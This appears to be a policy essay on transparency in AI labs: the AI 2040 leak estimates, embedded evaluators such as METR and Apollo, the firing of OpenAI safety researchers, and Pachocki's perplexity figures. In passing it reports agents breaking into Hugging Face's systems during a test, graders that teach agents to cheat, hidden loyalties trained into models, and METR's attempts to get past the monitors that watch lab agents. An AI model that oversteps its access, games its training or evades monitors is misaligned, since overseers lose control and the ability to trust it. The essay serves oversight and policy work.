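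Nobody has measured how decisive capability is in AI. Rivals matched o1 within months, which suggests that a lead has not been very decisive so far. That could change if a leading lab used its own models to speed up its research. Gan's *κ* represents much the same thing as decisiveness, and the results are very sensitive to it. Halving *κ* cuts the share of computing that the racing labs use for research from 50% to 8%, and doubling it raises that share to the 95% maximum.

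### Three levels of transparency in AI 2040

AI 2040, a scenario with policy plans attached, contains the most detailed proposal for publishing nearly everything. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit the pace of AI development and can check each other's data centres. All its options protect the weights of frontier models, because a stolen model would help both criminals and secret projects. The options differ mainly in who sees the training methods.

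| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the methods | Almost anyone, almost immediately | Researchers and auditors on site, with redacted reports for the public | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send information out |
| How methods get out | The labs publish them | Mostly in the heads of researchers who come and go | Breaches of security |
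| Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | About 67% | About 47% | About 14% |
| Public debate about safety | Very well informed | Depends on the redactions | Uninformed |

A fourth option bans AI research that needs a lot of computing, which would leave few new methods to leak.

Under total transparency, frontier research takes place in special data centres. The weights and some datasets and settings go into a database that no human can read. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning go into a second database, from which anyone can request material. Everything that leaves is public, and the outgoing connection carries only about one megabyte per second. This limit protects the weights but lets training methods through. A model the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte per parameter, would take 32 days to get out even if nobody else used the connection, while a description of a new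 training method would take less than a second.

Members of the public could also buy computing time inside these centres and run experiments on unfinished models. A university group could then use the same model as the company's researchers to test whether a new training method makes agents cheat.

The AI 2040 team calls its leak figures very rough best guesses and says its members are not security experts. The figure for total transparency is well below 100% because some progress comes from large datasets, which would mostly not leak. If the guesses are about right, filtered transparency would prevent only about 30% of the leaks that total transparency allows, because a researcher can memorise a method and leave with it. Preventing most of the remaining leaks would require confining the researchers.

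The team prefers total transparency mainly because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Officials currently have to ask people at the companies they regulate whether a new method is safe. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could find mistakes in a safety argument, and a court could judge whether a regulator had acted fairly. A company or government would also find it much harder to train a hidden loyalty into a model, because outsiders could trace each stage of its training.

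The team also makes Gan's point about incentives, with a concrete example. Many researchers think it helps safety when models reason in readable text. But each company has a reason to look for a more powerful design that reasons in a form people can't read, because a competitor may find it first. If every company could see the others' work, a company that gave up readable reasoning would gain only a brief advantage, and companies could stop looking for such designs without fear that a competitor would surprise them with one.

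### The case against publishing everything

AI 2040 admits that secret projects gain the most from total transparency. A government that runs one gets most of the world's training methods while publishing none of its own and ignoring the agreed speed limit. The paper's main answer is to prevent labs from discovering dangerous new methods, so that there is less to leak, but this works only if the speed limit is effective.

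The team acknowledges other weaknesses in the proposal. A company that must publish every result may avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests of how often its models misbehave. Leading companies would also object to giving their main advantage to competitors, and parts of the US government would object to giving it to China.

Most of the promised benefits depend on the agreement. If labs publish without a limit on speed, every developer can use a new method as fast as its chips allow. If they publish without inspections, a lab can hold back its best work. In 2026 neither the United States nor China could inspect the other's data centres in this way. AI 2040 is therefore an argument about what governments should negotiate, and a lab can't use it to justify releasing a powerful training method on its own.

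Total transparency could still help enforce an agreement once one existed. A company planning a forbidden training run can't predict what thousands of outsiders will look for in public records, whereas it can try to predict what a small team of auditors will check. This advantage disappears if the rule allows even a few exceptions for commercial secrets, because the company could use one to hide the run.

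### Reviewers inside the labs

An outside reviewer can check some of a lab's claims without the public seeing the methods. This applies the controlled access in Navaie's ladder to a whole company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

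METR's early work with the labs was weaker still. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that people should not think of METR as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It describes informal trials under confidentiality agreements, which gave METR no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (internal design).

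Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at the middle level can also publish without approval but see less. Evaluators at the lowest level, currently including the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

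Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

How well METR can review training methods depends heavily on which information is excluded. Anthropic told evaluators that adequate access includes information about how it trained its models, and reward rules and training environments are not on the list of exclusions. In principle, METR could therefore look for broken graders that teach an agent to cheat, which outsiders can't do with any closed model. But METR can't see the architecture, and a new architecture might make a model's reasoning unreadable. METR might notice that a new model writes down less of its reasoning but not be allowed to find out why.

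Published reports so far suggest that this kind of access produces useful work. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) because they could help someone misuse AI or were commercially sensitive, but it let METR read them. For a later report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five removed passages that METR had seen and more than two dozen questions that Anthropic had answered. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week attempts to get past the systems that watch for misbehaving agents inside a lab, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI that METR reported in October. Both attempts found new weaknesses, which a company's own staff might also have found but would have had less reason to tell anyone about.

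### Who decides what reviewers publish?

Before these arrangements, Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to be softening. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

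The companies feared that an evaluator would carry their methods to a competitor. Proposals to prevent this included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both precautions are reasonable, but a nervous employee may be less frank with an evaluator who is being watched, which is presumably why METR asked for private interviews with staff.

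One investigation showed how hard it is to withhold secrets without also withholding evidence. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The work was supposed to take two days but took six, spread over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of the agents' records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI then removed non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and they praised the access they eventually got. They also said they had worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected how they wrote and edited the report.

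An evaluator faces that pressure even with a full contractual right to publish, because it still needs the lab to give it access again next year.

OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will test several claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against the company. They will have access to training data, versions of models saved during training, and records of changes the company made to its training runs. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to check such a claim about reinforcement learning, and publishing only the method's equations would not help them much.

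Apollo's right to publish is more limited than METR's at Anthropic in one respect. Apollo can't use what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore get a conclusion without the facts behind it. thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

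The government has done little to settle these questions. Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September. The accord is voluntary, sets no rules for how evaluators should work and does not require the results to be public. As Gan notes, it also does not limit the speed of AI development, so the labs would have the same reasons to race even if the evaluators were excellent.

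### Sharing safety research between labs

Labs could also share safety methods with one another while keeping their capability methods private. Gan's model suggests that this would help, but that racing would undo some of the benefit. If shared findings made every lab's safety research 25% more productive and labs kept the same pace, the danger in the main example would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would respond by increasing their capability research from 50% to 61% of computing, so the danger would fall only to 66%, losing about a quarter of the benefit.

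Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leading developer in particular if developers that lose the race can also cause a disaster. In that case, the leader benefits less from its own caution and may skimp on it. Safety methods that are easier to use would partly offset that temptation.

Outside evaluators could pass safety lessons between labs without passing on anything else. A person who has found a weakness in one company's monitoring knows what to look for in another's. The proposed ban on working at two labs at once would slow this down, as would strict confidentiality. A safety lesson may also reveal a capability method, because the two are hard to separate, which is also why labs have trouble deciding which of their papers are about safety.

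OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how risky such conversations can be for employees. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led a 2025 paper that argued for keeping models' reasoning readable, written with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a co-author. According to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal in August 2026 for labs to agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. It resembled one by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he had first removed the company's secrets.

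On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team suspected the three researchers of telling Greenblatt about the design of its models, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

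OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It says it had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never got a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Korbak says disappearing messages are a normal security precaution in Silicon Valley. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired,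 denies leaking anything to The Information.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing the secret it wants to protect. But Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. If so, the dismissals, justified or not, could weaken the new evaluations. Korbak has asked for clear written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator, which would burden OpenAI very little.

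### Pachocki's disclosure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took another approach in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He published measurements of how much the company's pre-training had improved since GPT-3.5, but not the methods it used. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

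OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower figure means better predictions. The third column converts each figure into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
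|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful written reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| The next range he expects to matter | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction came with large changes in ability that nobody had foreseen from the numbers. Pachocki thinks AI systems could start making rapid improvements to pre-training as early as 2027, and that safety research would probably not keep up. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the range in the last row is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants, and that the essay announced no agreement between companies.

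Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. They show a steep improvement in 2026, which might persuade a rival to spend more on pre-training. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, that would be most dangerous if a small lead were enough to win the race. But a rival can't learn from the figures how to get the same improvement, so OpenAI gave away much less than it would have by publishing a method.

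Perplexity has a serious flaw as the basis for a common limit, because it does not register gains from RL after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 is barely better on OpenAI's graph than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly everything that turned language models into reasoning models and agents. A lab that reached the limit could keep improving its training environments and never cross it. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and proposes combining perplexity with other measures. Labs also test on different text and divide it into tokens differently, so they would need a shared test to compare their figures. If that test were public, it could end up in their training data.

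A voluntary limit would face the problem that Gan found with voluntary pledges. Each lab gains by speeding up again once the others have slowed down. Amodei has since turned to legislation. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, his second essay on pacing the frontier set out five things that AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them on its own.
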